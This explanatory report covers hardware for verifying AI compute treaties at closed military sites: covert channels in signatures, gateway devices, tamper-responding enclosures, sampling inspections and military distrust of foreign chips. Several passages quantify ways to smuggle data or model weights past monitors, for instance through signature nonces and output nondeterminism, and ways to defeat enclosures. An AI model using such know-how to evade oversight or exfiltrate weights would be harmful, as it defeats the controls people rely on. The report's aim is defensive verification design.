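The plan had already passed expert review. According to ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), the defence company TRW had developed it with the National Security Agency (NSA), and Sandia saw the plan only because it was helping with the hardware. The NSA accepted that the attack worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent. The United States never used the system, which Simmons attributed to cost. Some of the background is uncertain, as one of the blog's readers doubted its account of the treaty limits, and ScienceBlogs suggests that Simmons may have confused the Minuteman with the later MX missile.

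*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains the simplest way to hide information in an approved message. The sender has two secret keys, and each turns the same message into a different coded text. Both texts decode to the agreed message, so the host lets either one through. The receiver learns one extra bit from which one arrived. Simmons then showed that some digital signatures could hide a message as long as the open one.

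### What 20,000 signatures could carry

Many modern signature schemes still have this weakness, because the device picks a new random number, typically 256 bits long, every time it signs. A rigged device could use secret data, encrypted to look random, as that number. Anyone who knew the device's secret key could then recover all 256 bits from the signature. The rival might well know the key if it had made the device.

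If each of the 20,000 chips sent out one signature a month, the hidden message could be

20,000 × 256 bits = 5.12 million bits, or 640 kilobytes

That is enough to leak about 100,000 words of text or 20,000 encryption keys, but far too little to steal a large AI model. Leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 130,000 years.

A rival without the secret keys could still receive data hidden in the signatures. As *Nuclear Command and Control* explains, the device can try random numbers until the signature contains the desired bits in an agreed place. Hiding 20 bits this way takes about a million tries, which a processor could manage between monthly reports. Across 20,000 chips, that would give the rival 50 kilobytes a month.

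A rigged system could hide secrets in the reported total and the list of failed chips, as well as in signatures. A total of 2.1 × 10²⁵ has 26 digits when written in full, and the host may have no independent count that would reveal a change in the last 20. Those digits could hold about 66 bits. The system could also choose which chips appear to fail. If the report lists 50 silent chips out of 20,000, the choice of those 50 could carry about 500 bits. Rounding the total and giving only the number of silent chips would remove nearly all of this capacity, but the verifier might need the list to make sure that the host hands over its broken chips.

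Commitments and range proofs create a similar risk because they also contain random numbers. A 608-byte range proof gives a rigged device considerably more room to hide secrets than a single signature does.

### Removing the free choices

*Nuclear Command and Control* recommends a signature scheme that uses no random number, such as RSA. In the deterministic form of RSA, each message has exactly one valid signature, so a signature that the host has checked with the public key can't contain hidden information. Some other schemes calculate their "random" number from the message and the secret key. These are less useful here because the host would need the secret key to check that the device calculated the number correctly.

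Where a message must contain a random number, the two sides can generate it jointly. Each device picks a number and sends a commitment to it, and then both reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit. If the host's device picks 1011 and the verifier's picks 0110, the result is 1101, with a 1 wherever the two digits differ. Neither side can steer the result, because each had to choose before seeing the other's number. This method does not work directly for signatures, because anyone who learns the random number used in a signature can usually calculate the device's secret key.

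The facility could also keep the chips' signatures inside the building and send out only the aggregate report, with one signature. That would cut the capacity for hidden data from 640 kilobytes to 32 bytes. But 32 bytes is enough for one encryption key, which the rival might use to read many messages it had already intercepted, so this signature should also be RSA-type. The disadvantage is that the verifier would have to trust the device that adds up the chips' statements.

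A *one-way link* prevents the verifier from sending commands to a rigged device. The link is an optical fibre with a laser at one end and only a light sensor at the other. The verifier's monthly challenge still has to reach the device, and it could be a command disguised as a random number. The host could prevent this by hashing the challenge together with a random number of its own and giving the device the hash. The verifier could still check the replies once the host told it that number.

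### The Secure Gateway Device

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published in June 2026, describes a Secure Gateway Device that combines several of these measures. The device is meant for commercial data centres and would sit on every link between a cluster and the outside world.

1. The host's and the verifier's equipment generate random numbers jointly, in advance.
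2. A filter uses these numbers to overwrite any part of a data packet's header that the sender could choose freely. It then holds the packets and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries no message.
3. A processor that the verifier relies on hashes the contents of the packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
4. A passive optical splitter, a glass component with no electronics, divides the light in that fibre and gives the host a copy. The host recalculates the hashes to check that nothing else is leaving.
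5. Equipment controlled by the host retimes the hashes, in case the processor is signalling through small delays. The verifier uses a second splitter to check that the host hasn't changed them.

The main advantage is that neither government has to trust the other's processors, only simple optical parts that both can inspect. The verifier could later pick some hashes and require the host to take the original data to a secure facility, which would rerun the computation. If the host had misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching it.

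The design assumes that someone guards the building well enough to rule out any other link, and that the host keeps all its traffic for as long as the agreement requires. The researchers expect a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months.

A host could still smuggle out data, and the biggest gap is in the text that AI models produce. Reruns don't reproduce this text exactly, so the checks have to tolerate small differences. In a cluster of 200,000 chips, a host could use those differences to send out an estimated 40 megabits per second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. Faked hardware failures could carry an estimated 1,000 bits a day. The device does not address leaks through radio signals, power lines or heat.

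Most of these gaps don't matter for a closed military facility. They would let a host smuggle out the results of secret work, and the treaty already lets the host take whatever it likes out of the building. The facility has no need for the packet filter or for hashes of all its traffic. What it can use is the equipment that protects the host from the verifier's device, namely the splitter and the retimer. A closed site could combine them with the cryptography as follows:

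1. The host gives the metering device a random number for the month's commitment.
2. The device commits to the total for the year so far and signs the commitment with an RSA-type signature. It tells the host the total.
3. The signed commitment leaves the device through a one-way fibre, and a splitter sends a copy to the host's computer.
4. The host recalculates the commitment and checks the signature.
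5. The host's own computer produces the range proof and sends everything to the verifier at a fixed time.

The verifier can safely let the host choose the random number and produce the proof, because neither helps the host change the committed total. The verifier also doesn't need a second splitter, because any change to the commitment would invalidate the signature. The whole message would be about a kilobyte, so the host could print it and send it by courier, which would remove any signal hidden in the light or its timing.

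Under this arrangement, a rigged device would have few ways to leak secrets. It could fail to report in a particular month, which might convey one bit, or transmit by radio, which the host could block by shielding the room.

A more serious leak could happen when hardware leaves the building. A guarantee processor has access to the workload, and a rigged one with permanent memory could store data for years. If the treaty required the host to send out randomly chosen chips for examination, the rival could collect far more data from one chip than from decades of monthly messages. The host would want to destroy each chip's memory before it left, or have the inspectors examine the chip in a room the host controls. Either precaution would make it harder for the inspectors to tell whether the host had tampered with the chip.

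## Could the host state falsify the report?

The host of a closed facility has better opportunities to tamper than almost any other attacker of secure hardware. A thief who steals a bank's key-storage device has to work quickly and may have only one device. The host would keep 20,000 devices in its own building for years, with help from state laboratories and no foreign inspectors watching. It could also build replicas and practise on them until a technique worked reliably before touching a registered device.

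Most secure hardware protects its owner from outsiders. O'Gara and colleagues point out that with monitoring hardware, the owner is the possible attacker. Petrie and Aarne expect that a state could put hundreds of specialists to work on evading a treaty. They compare this with Volkswagen's emissions fraud, in which dozens of employees helped cheat on emissions tests. A state could also classify the whole project.

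### What the host would have to alter

The host could falsify the count by moving registered chips to another building and having something else answer the challenges in their place. That would require a copy of each missing chip's device key. Every key is different, so the host would have to extract 1,000 keys to move 1,000 chips.

To report a false location, the host would also need copied keys, as O'Gara and colleagues note. If the facility uses a sealed beacon to locate its chips, the host could instead try to move the beacon without setting off its sensors.

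The host could falsify the total without extracting any keys, by interfering with a chip's meter so that the device signs a figure that is too low. Each altered chip could hide at most 3.2 × 10²² FLOP a year, its maximum output at full speed. To perform twice a yearly allowance of 10²⁶ FLOP, the host would have to alter about 3,200 chips.

The host might find it easier to attack the device that adds up the chips' statements, because altering that one device could falsify the whole total. The beacon is a similar target, and both need stronger protection than any single chip.

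### Keys and firmware

On current hardware, the vendor usually generates each chip's key and fuses it into the chip. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, warns that anyone who has a key, or can certify a new one, could in principle produce valid attestations without the chip. It is safer for the device to generate its own key on the production line and release only the public half, so that no employee has a copy. The registry would also have to accept new entries only if both sides approved them.

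Secure boot would keep unsigned firmware off the device, and a related technique called measured boot would record what the device loaded. The first code to run is permanently built into the chip. It hashes the next piece of firmware before starting it, and each later piece does the same:

new record = hash of (old record + hash of the next piece)

The final record depends on which pieces of firmware the device loaded and in what order. The device includes this record in its attestation, and the verifier compares it with the value for the approved firmware.

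The record covers only start-up. Gloria Z notes that an approved program may be present without running, and that an attacker may change the software later. A machine could also run an attested monitoring program in one isolated section while unmonitored work runs in another. This is a good reason to put the meter where all the work must pass, as in the guarantee-processor design.

These measures are much weaker if the attacker can reach the circuits. Researchers have shown that physical access can defeat attestation on mainstream server processors. Nvidia, AMD and Intel all exclude physical attacks from the threats their protections cover, and none makes this exclusion prominent, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025). Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, lists the lack of physical security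 among the serious limitations of current designs. A closed facility would therefore need a casing that today's server chips lack.

### How an enclosure detects opening

A *tamper-evident* enclosure shows afterwards that someone opened it. A *tamper-responding* one detects the opening as it happens and erases its keys or disables the device.

The usual tamper-responding design wraps the electronics in a fine mesh of conductors. A circuit measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance (its ability to hold electric charge), which changes if someone cuts or drills through the mesh. Other sensors can watch for radiation, lasers, and unusual voltages or temperatures. A battery keeps the circuit running when the power is off. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, who work on such enclosures, say the drawbacks of battery-backed monitoring often discourage its use. In a treaty, one drawback would be that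 a dead battery might look like an attack.

Erasing the key is a good response to tampering in a closed facility. A chip without its key can't answer the next challenge, and if the verifier assumes that chips that don't answer are running at full speed, the host gains nothing by opening one. Petrie and Aarne also describe ways to destroy the chip itself, such as a burst of high voltage. A speaker at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) presented a way to do this to a GPU with commercially available products. Destroying the chip makes sense if the treaty has to stop the host from using it. A report of totals doesn't require that, and a false alarm would destroy an expensive chip instead of only erasing its key.

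A *physically unclonable function* doesn't need the battery. Every mesh has tiny variations that the manufacturer can't control or reproduce. Each time the device starts, it calculates its key from measurements of these variations. If someone has drilled through the mesh, the measurements change and the device gets the wrong key. Petrie and Aarne warn that the calculation may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks, while active sensors can respond in milliseconds. Ordinary circuits hold the key while the device is using it, so Petrie and Aarne suggest placing those circuits where nobody can reach them without first destroying the mesh.

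Radio can detect tampering with a larger casing. Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, put two antennas inside a working desktop computer and measured how signals travelled between them. A robot pushed a needle 0.3 mm thick through the lid at 250 points, to a depth of 20 mm. Using a 7 GHz range of frequencies, the system detected every insertion, with the threshold set so that the untouched computer caused no false alarms. With a range of only 20 MHz, it missed 77% of the insertions.

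The researchers also considered an attacker who copies the enclosure to learn how the signals behave, as the host of a closed facility might. To counter this, they used a panel of 64 small reflectors, each with two settings. Each combination of settings changes the signals' path differently, and the attacker doesn't know which one is in use. A good combination also improved detection in the narrow range. At one frequency, the share of missed insertions varied from 36% to 70% across 50 random combinations. The experiment is encouraging, but it tested one kind of intrusion into one desktop computer.

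Heat and repairs make AI servers harder to enclose. A modern AI chip can give off 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to pass through the casing. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling air openings with a metal foam that leaves no straight path into the casing, or keeping the liquid in a closed loop that transfers its heat to a second loop at the casing wall.

During a training run on 16,000 chips, Meta had 466 interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, the example facility would have about 11 a day. Many would need only a restart, but staff would still have to replace parts often. An enclosure around a whole rack could hold spare chips, so staff wouldn't have to open it after every failure. It would also be quicker to design than an enclosure for each chip, but a host that got through it would reach every chip inside.

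### What the highest security rating tests

FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for devices that store and use secret keys, has four levels. Level 2 requires a device to show evidence of tampering. Level 3 requires it to erase its keys if someone opens a cover or door. Level 4 requires a complete envelope that detects penetration from any direction and triggers immediate erasure, as well as protection against abnormal voltages and temperatures.

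In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices with the highest rating under the FIPS 140 standards, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, but it was unclear how well they would withstand an attack by a state. Petrie and Aarne add that researchers did break an older IBM device by attacking its software, which left the casing intact.

A level 4 certificate would be useful evidence for a treaty, but it would not settle whether the host state could falsify the report. Accredited laboratories check a device against a list of requirements, whereas a state could give hundreds of specialists several years and a supply of replicas to find a way in. Certification also does not establish that the figures a device signs are true. If the operation counter is outside the envelope, the host can feed the device false readings even if its keys are perfectly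 protected.

Petrie and Aarne found little public information about how the top-rated devices resist tampering, probably because their makers rely partly on secrecy to protect them. Two rival states would each want to examine a device's design before trusting it, but this would also show the host how to build replicas.

### Enclosures for AI servers

AI companies also want secure enclosures, because a thief with access to a server might steal a valuable model. The start-up TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware. In a recruitment post, jonathan h says the product prevents even nanometre-scale changes to a chip and stops attackers from disabling governance mechanisms on it. This is the company's own description, and the post gives no test results.

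*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for protecting AI models, calls for shielded rack enclosures and for accelerators that protect a model even under physical attack. These requirements could create a market for the parts a treaty needs. But they are meant to protect a company's models from intruders, with the guards helping the company, whereas in a military facility the guards would work for the host state, which might itself tamper with the hardware.

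Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts the data on every link among a rack's 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, as VentureBeat reported. In early 2025, Nvidia's protected mode did not extend beyond a single server. Encrypting the links makes it harder to read or change data moving between chips, but it doesn't show whether anyone has opened a chip's casing.

In 2025, Baker and colleagues listed tamper-proof server enclosures among the unsolved problems of verification. They expected hardware-based checks to remain open to circumvention until research made substantial progress. Petrie and Aarne estimated that a simpler, tamper-evident enclosure for existing data centres would take 2 to 10 person-years of work and could be in use within one to three years. In a closed facility, the simpler enclosure is useful only if someone outside the host's control eventually examines it for signs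 of tampering.

### Evidence, guards or oversight

Ansari argues that treaty hardware should leave evidence of tampering but need not be tamper-proof. He accepts that a state with specialised laboratories could alter individual chips, but considers altering thousands economically implausible. Inspections, cross-sections of sample chips or inconsistencies in the registry could later expose a state that attacked its own chips. He compares this with the approach of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites.

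How well attacks scale depends on the effort needed to alter each device, which nobody outside a few governments knows. Suppose the host had ten laboratories and each took a week to alter one device. Together they could alter 520 a year, so they would need about six years to alter the 3,200 required to double the facility's allowance. If practice cut the time to a day per device, they would finish in less than a year. These rates are invented, and Petrie and Aarne say the cost per device is difficult to estimate. Ansari's approach would also be difficult to apply at a closed site because inspections and cross-sections both require access to the chips. Without access, the verifier would have only the registry.

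Naci Cankaya, the lead author of *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, has less confidence in enclosures. In a working paper, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, he argues that full assurance against a highly capable attacker is unlikely in the near future and may never come. He therefore proposes that cameras, sensors or vetted guards of diverse backgrounds watch the verification equipment. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* also relies on guards, cameras and fences, along with cheap enclosures and unannounced hardware inspections. It estimates that the equipment would cost less than 1% of the cluster's cost.

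The guards at a closed facility would work for the host, so they would keep out foreign spies but not the host's own engineers. The two states might agree to jointly watch one small room containing the beacon and the adding device, but a military probably wouldn't allow foreign guards among its 20,000 chips.

Cameras might be easier to accept. In a talk, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Onni Aarne proposed tamper-evident cameras that third parties could access. A military would probably refuse to send out live pictures, but it could keep the recordings and release only their hashes. If it later showed the verifier a particular hour, the verifier could check that recording against its hash. The host might also tamper with the cameras.

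Petrie and Aarne concede that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures. They would also rely on random inspections, intelligence work and incentives for whistleblowers. A closed facility rules out the inspections and makes whistleblowing much harder, since employees who reveal military secrets risk long prison sentences. Intelligence agencies might still discover a programme that employed hundreds of people, but a verifier could not count on it.

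None of these approaches works well if every device stays in the building permanently, so if inspectors can't enter, some of the devices have to be taken out.

### A host that does not want to be caught

Hardware may deter a state from tampering even if it can't prevent it. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish *covert* adversaries, who will spend heavily on cheating but want to avoid discovery, from *open* ones, who don't care if they are caught. Petrie and Aarne treat states under a verified treaty as covert adversaries, because a state willing to break the treaty openly would have no need to fake its reports.

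The argument for relying on deterrence is that a covert adversary should refrain from cheating if

chance of being caught × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

If the host would lose five times as much from discovery as it could gain from falsifying the report, a 20% chance of being caught is enough to deter it. Cankaya points out that the host's need for secrecy helps the defender, because a single failure exposes a covert attacker, while an open one can keep trying after each failure.

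The host can weaken this advantage by practising on replicas until its technique rarely fails. The argument also holds only if the host continues to value the treaty. If it came to believe it could win an AI race, it would have less to lose from discovery, and a small risk might no longer deter it.

### Sampling without admitting inspectors

The verifier does not have to examine every device. If the host has altered a fraction *p* of them and the verifier examines *k*, chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one altered device is

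1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose the host has altered 1% of the devices, or 200 chips. Each device the verifier examines has a 99% chance of being untouched. The chance that all 300 in a sample are untouched is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the verifier has a 95% chance of finding an altered one. The verifier can detect larger frauds with much smaller samples.

| Altered chips | Share of the facility | Most they could hide in a year, FLOP | Devices to examine for a 95% chance |
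|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 6.3 × 10²³ | About 3,000 |
| 200 | 1% | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | About 300 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 59 |
| 3,200 | 16% | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 18 |

Sampling therefore suits a cap on total operations, which the host can greatly exceed only by altering many chips. It is much less suited to a low limit on single training runs, because 200 altered chips running at full speed could secretly perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 58 days.

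A closed facility could spread its sample over the year by sending out 25 modules a month, each with its chip, guarantee processor and enclosure. No published procedure for this appears to exist, but one might work as follows:

1. The two sides use jointly generated random numbers to pick 25 device keys.
2. The host brings those modules to a room at the gate within a day, still sealed.
3. Each module signs a new challenge and its record of the firmware it loaded.
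4. Inspectors compare the seals and the mesh with measurements from the factory.
5. The host removes and destroys every part that can store data, while the inspectors watch.
6. The inspectors take away the casing and the remaining parts, and both sides register replacements.

This order reduces the conflict between protecting the military's data and preserving evidence. The casing and mesh never hold any of the workload, so the host can hand them over intact. The firmware record is sent out as a short signed message before the host destroys the memory. Inspectors could not examine the destroyed parts in a laboratory, so they could miss an alteration that left no trace on the casing or in the firmware record. They could examine some complete modules before installation, when the modules contain no secrets, but a survey cited in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*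 found that no single technique could reliably rule out flaws planted during manufacture.

The host must not be able to choose the sample. Chips that break down will leave the building anyway, but they would not be a reliable sample, because the host could keep altered chips out of it. If the host failed to produce a selected module, the verifier would have to treat that module as altered until the host explained what had happened. Otherwise, the host could claim to have lost the modules it had opened.

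In its first month, this sampling would have a 22% chance of exposing a host that had altered 1% of its chips, and a 99% chance if the host had altered 16%. These figures assume that inspectors recognise every altered chip they see. If they recognised only one in ten, a year's sample of 300 chips would have a 26% chance of exposing a host that had altered 1%, but still a 99% chance if it had altered 16%.

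The more serious danger is a technique that fools the inspectors every time. The formula assumes that each examination is a separate chance to detect tampering, but a host that could reseal the casing perfectly would pass all 300. Petrie and Aarne report that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated. They recommend using several kinds of seal and sensor together, so that the host would have to defeat them all.

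Sampling cannot protect the device that adds up the total, because there is only one. The verifier could instead have the host replace it every month and examine each one removed. The host should find this easier to accept than giving up chips, because the device handles only the chips' totals and never the workload. The facility could also run three such devices from different manufacturers, with any disagreement between their totals triggering an investigation. The host would then have to alter all three in the same way to avoid detection. The beacon is harder to replace, because someone has to confirm the position of each new one.

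The verifier could also keep the casings it receives and examine them again years later with better instruments. A host can't test its work in advance against inspection methods that don't exist yet.

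## Would a military trust the hardware?

To make its report hard to falsify, the host would have to fill its building with sealed equipment that its staff may not open. A rival would have helped design this equipment and might have made some of it. Militaries employ security officers to keep such equipment out, so the designers have to satisfy those officers as well as the verifier.

### What the host would fear

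| Fear | How the hardware could cause harm | Does it help if the device can only report? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | It copies secret data and smuggles the copies out | No |
| Remote shutdown | The rival sends a command or withholds a licence, and the chips stop | Yes, if the host can confirm that the device has no other powers |
| Targeting | The report or a hidden radio signal gives away where the chips are | No |
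| Dependence on a foreign supplier | In a war, the supplier stops sending spare parts, updates and keys | Mostly, because the chips can keep running without the reports |

The fear of espionage has a precedent. For decades, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments. They rigged many of the machines to read the customers' messages. A guarantee processor has access to whatever its chip is working on, so a rigged one could be even more useful to a spy. One-way links and signatures without random numbers would block most of the ways it could send data out, but the host would still have to believe that nobody had found another.

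At a declared site, the main targeting danger is that a transmitter hidden inside a device could show an enemy which bunker holds the chips.

Dependence on a foreign supplier would build up slowly. Suppose 1% of the example facility's 20,000 meters failed each month. The host would need 4,800 spares to keep reporting through a two-year war without new supplies. The verifier would not want the host to practise tampering on these spares, so the two sides might have to store them under joint seal.

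### A device that can only report

If the hardware can only report, a fault or a hostile command could at worst produce a false or missing report. The two governments would then have a dispute, but the chips would keep working. Hardware that can also disable chips could stop intelligence analysis during a war. Before accepting it, a military would have to be far more certain of the design, the secret keys and everyone with access to them.

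The host also has to confirm that the meter can only report, since a hidden off-switch would not be visible from outside. The guarantee processor that Petrie and Aarne favour sits in the path of the data, so it could cut off the chip. A safer layout would give the meter only a copy of the data. On an optical fibre, a passive splitter like the one in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* would divide the light, so part of it would reach the chip whatever the meter did. The host could confirm this by examining the splitter, which is a piece of glass. But many links inside AI servers are copper, so designers would need another way to copy those signals.

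Baker and colleagues give a different reason for keeping the meter off the AI chip. If one chip both runs the work and verifies it, improving security may require changing the whole chip, which its maker has little commercial reason to do. They expect on-chip mechanisms to have irreparable flaws unless there is a major effort, which might include replacing millions of chips. A separate meter would also give the host a much smaller object to examine.

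Supporters of the US Chip Security Act, the bill on tracking exported chips, make the same distinction between reporting and disabling. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. The wording it quotes is weaker, and a foreign military would notice that. It only rules out reading the bill as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing (disabling a chip outside a permitted area).

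### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

The best recent evidence of how a government reacts to such hardware comes from China. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip designed to comply with American export limits. The United States had let sales of the chip resume only about two weeks earlier. According to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025), the regulator cited unnamed American experts who said that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking, locating and remotely disabling its chips. It also mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. China's state news agency said the summons was meant to protect Chinese users' data (Xinhua, 2025).

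Nvidia denied that its chips had any such functions. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued that hackers who found a way to operate a built-in off-switch could shut down hospitals or air-traffic systems that use the chips. Nvidia pointed to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a way for the government to read messages. Researchers found basic flaws in it, and the government's access undermined users' confidence. Nvidia contrasted such features with optional monitoring software that the customer knows about and controls.

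A treaty meter falls between these categories. The host would know about it and have agreed to it, but could not switch it off without breaking the treaty.

Within two weeks of the denial, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging firms from using the H20. According to Advisor Perspectives (2025), the advice was strongest for government and national-security work but was not an outright ban. Capital Brief's *China tells companies not to use Nvidia H20 chips in fresh guidance* reported Nvidia's reply that the H20 was neither a military product nor meant for government infrastructure. The caution extended beyond AI. The Hoover Institution (2025) listed a South China Morning Post headline from the same week about China's giant Xiluodu dam ending its use of Western industrial chips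 over security concerns.

By November 2025, China had told new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Regulators ordered projects less than 30% complete to remove any foreign chips already installed, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025).

Security may not have been Beijing's only motive, because it also wants customers for Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. Its treatment of commercial buyers suggests that it worries more about some uses than others. The first deliveries of a more powerful Nvidia chip, the H200, reached ByteDance and Tencent in August 2026 under case-by-case Chinese import licences (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Beijing may still refuse to put American chips in military data centres.

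Nobody has publicly shown that the H20 could track or disable itself. According to Newsroom America, Representative Foster later said that Nvidia had privately called tracking feasible. His statement is evidence that the technology could be built, but not that the H20 contained it. Beijing also had a concrete reason for suspicion, since American authorities were hiding trackers in shipments of AI servers at about that time.

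Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software also shows how reporting requirements can expand. It began as an optional tool, and within a year Nvidia announced that it would be compulsory for some overseas customers. A military that agreed to a meter could reasonably worry that its rival would ask for more reporting once the hardware was in place. Building the meter's functions into its circuits, so that no update could add new ones, would reduce this worry but would also make mistakes impossible to correct.

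Chinese buyers have also had good reason to fear dependence on a foreign supplier. The United States blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. On November 17, 2026, three months after the first deliveries of the H200, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling it in China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) noted that the US government had approved the sales. China's military would almost certainly want a meter that works with Chinese chips and that Chinese factories can replace.

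### Foreign equipment that militaries accept

Militaries do use equipment from allies even when it is sealed or sends data abroad. The original logistics software for the American F-35 fighter sent maintenance data from partner countries' aircraft to the United States. Several partners objected that the data could reveal how they used their aircraft. They kept the aircraft but insisted on controlling what data it sent. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, then developed software that lets each country hold back or delay sensitive data before it leaves.

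In March 2025, after the United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine, some Europeans asked whether it could remotely disable their F-35s. The Pentagon's F-35 office denied that a kill switch existed. Critics answered that the United States hardly needed one, because the aircraft soon become much less useful without American spare parts and software updates. The denial did little to address this fear of dependence.

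Allied forces also use military GPS receivers containing a tamper-resistant American security module, which needs secret keys that the United States controls. In return, the allies get a signal that is harder for an enemy to fake. India was more hesitant about encrypted American communications equipment. It signed the agreement needed to buy the equipment only in 2018, after years of concern that the United States might use it to listen in on Indian forces.

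Rules for classified buildings make such bargains harder. In rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence, American rules ban mobile phones and strictly control other devices that can transmit. A 2018 law bars federal agencies from buying telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A Huawei meter for American military chips would probably need an exemption from Congress.

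These cases suggest that a military will tolerate a sealed foreign device if it gets something valuable in return and trusts the supplier's intentions. A treaty between rivals might provide enough benefit, but technical evidence would have to take the place of that trust.

### Why one chip is hard for two rivals to trust

If the two states agreed on a single guarantee processor, each would need to know that the published design contained no hidden functions and that every finished chip matched it. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the ways to establish this, from design to fabrication, and finds that no single technique gives enough protection.

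An attacker could tamper with a chip at several stages. Chip designers often buy ready-made circuit blocks from other companies, and one of these could contain a secret function. At the factory, someone could alter the dopants, tiny amounts of other elements that control how each transistor behaves. The circuit's layout would stay the same, so even an electron microscope might not reveal the change. Later, someone could put a different piece of silicon into the package. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* notes that nobody can patch these alterations once the chips are in use.

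Ilhan and colleagues recommend combining several defences and applying the strictest checks to the most critical chips. That would favour a treaty with a small separate meter, because the two states could check the meter most strictly and worry less about the AI chip beside it. The survey also proposes neutral bodies to verify manufacturing, and ways to share evidence without exposing a factory's trade secrets.

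Nuclear arms control offers a discouraging precedent. Researchers have tried for about three decades to build electronics that could confirm that an object is a warhead without revealing its design, and that both sides would trust. Cankaya judges that they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University used an old one, building a warhead-measuring device around the 6502, a 1975 processor with about 3,500 transistors. Nobody is likely to have rigged a chip that old to cheat on a future treaty, and inspectors can examine all of its circuits. An H100 has more than 20 million times as many transistors.

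A device that only adds up monthly totals could perhaps be almost that simple, but a guarantee processor that follows a modern AI chip's work would have to be more complex.

### Open and joint designs

Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to begin with existing security chips and then move to a more trusted standard. They doubt that commercial designs would be good enough in the long run. Chipmakers rush products out, buyers can rarely judge how secure a chip is, and the security features are often closely tied to the maker's proprietary systems.

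Open-source designs would let both states' military experts and outside researchers check every detail for flaws. OpenTitan is a published design for a complete security chip, and Caliptra is a smaller block that manufacturers can build into data-centre processors. Either could supply much of what a meter needs to hold its key and sign its statements.

An open design doesn't prove that the factory followed it, and experts may miss a subtle weakness planted in the design. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They think such weaknesses could be even harder to find in a physical casing, because engineers understand physical defences less well than cryptography.

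They propose that the two sides design the most sensitive parts together from the beginning. Each side would have to justify every choice, and both would keep only the choices that neither suspected of a hidden purpose. This seems most useful for the secure enclosure, which, unlike some software, can't be verified with mathematical proofs. Joint design would be slow, however, and would teach the host exactly how the enclosure detects intruders. The verifier would therefore have to rely on features that the host can't copy even with the plans, such as the random variations in each mesh.

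Researchers have begun to discuss how to organise such work. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), written by American, Chinese and other researchers, considers three complementary ways to verify commitments on AI, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. It also discusses how the two countries could pursue research on verification that both trust, and stresses that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. Agreement among scholars on a research agenda is a modest step, and neither military has endorsed it, but a jointly designed enclosure would need this kind of cooperation first.

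### Paired processors and enclosures made by the rival

Aarne and Petrie also propose using two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, that do the same job. All data passes through both, and the device locks if their outputs differ. The host could falsify a result only by compromising both processors, and a rigged processor could not add secret data to the output without causing a mismatch.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that the second processor might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the chips' cost. If the example facility's chips cost $30,000 each, the extra 5% would be $30 million.

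For a military, the lock is the weak point, because a rival could make its processor return a wrong answer and stop the chip. That would bring back the fear of remote shutdown. A meter that only reports doesn't need a lock. Each processor could sign its own total, and if the totals didn't match, the chips would keep running but that month's report would be invalid.

The original proposal also requires both sides to trust the casing around the mechanism that compares the two outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. A report-only meter would avoid this problem because each side could compare the two totals itself. The host could do so before releasing them, to make sure that the rival's processor had added nothing, and the verifier could do so again on arrival. The verifier's processor would still need protection from the host, and the host would still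 have a rival's device close to its secret data.

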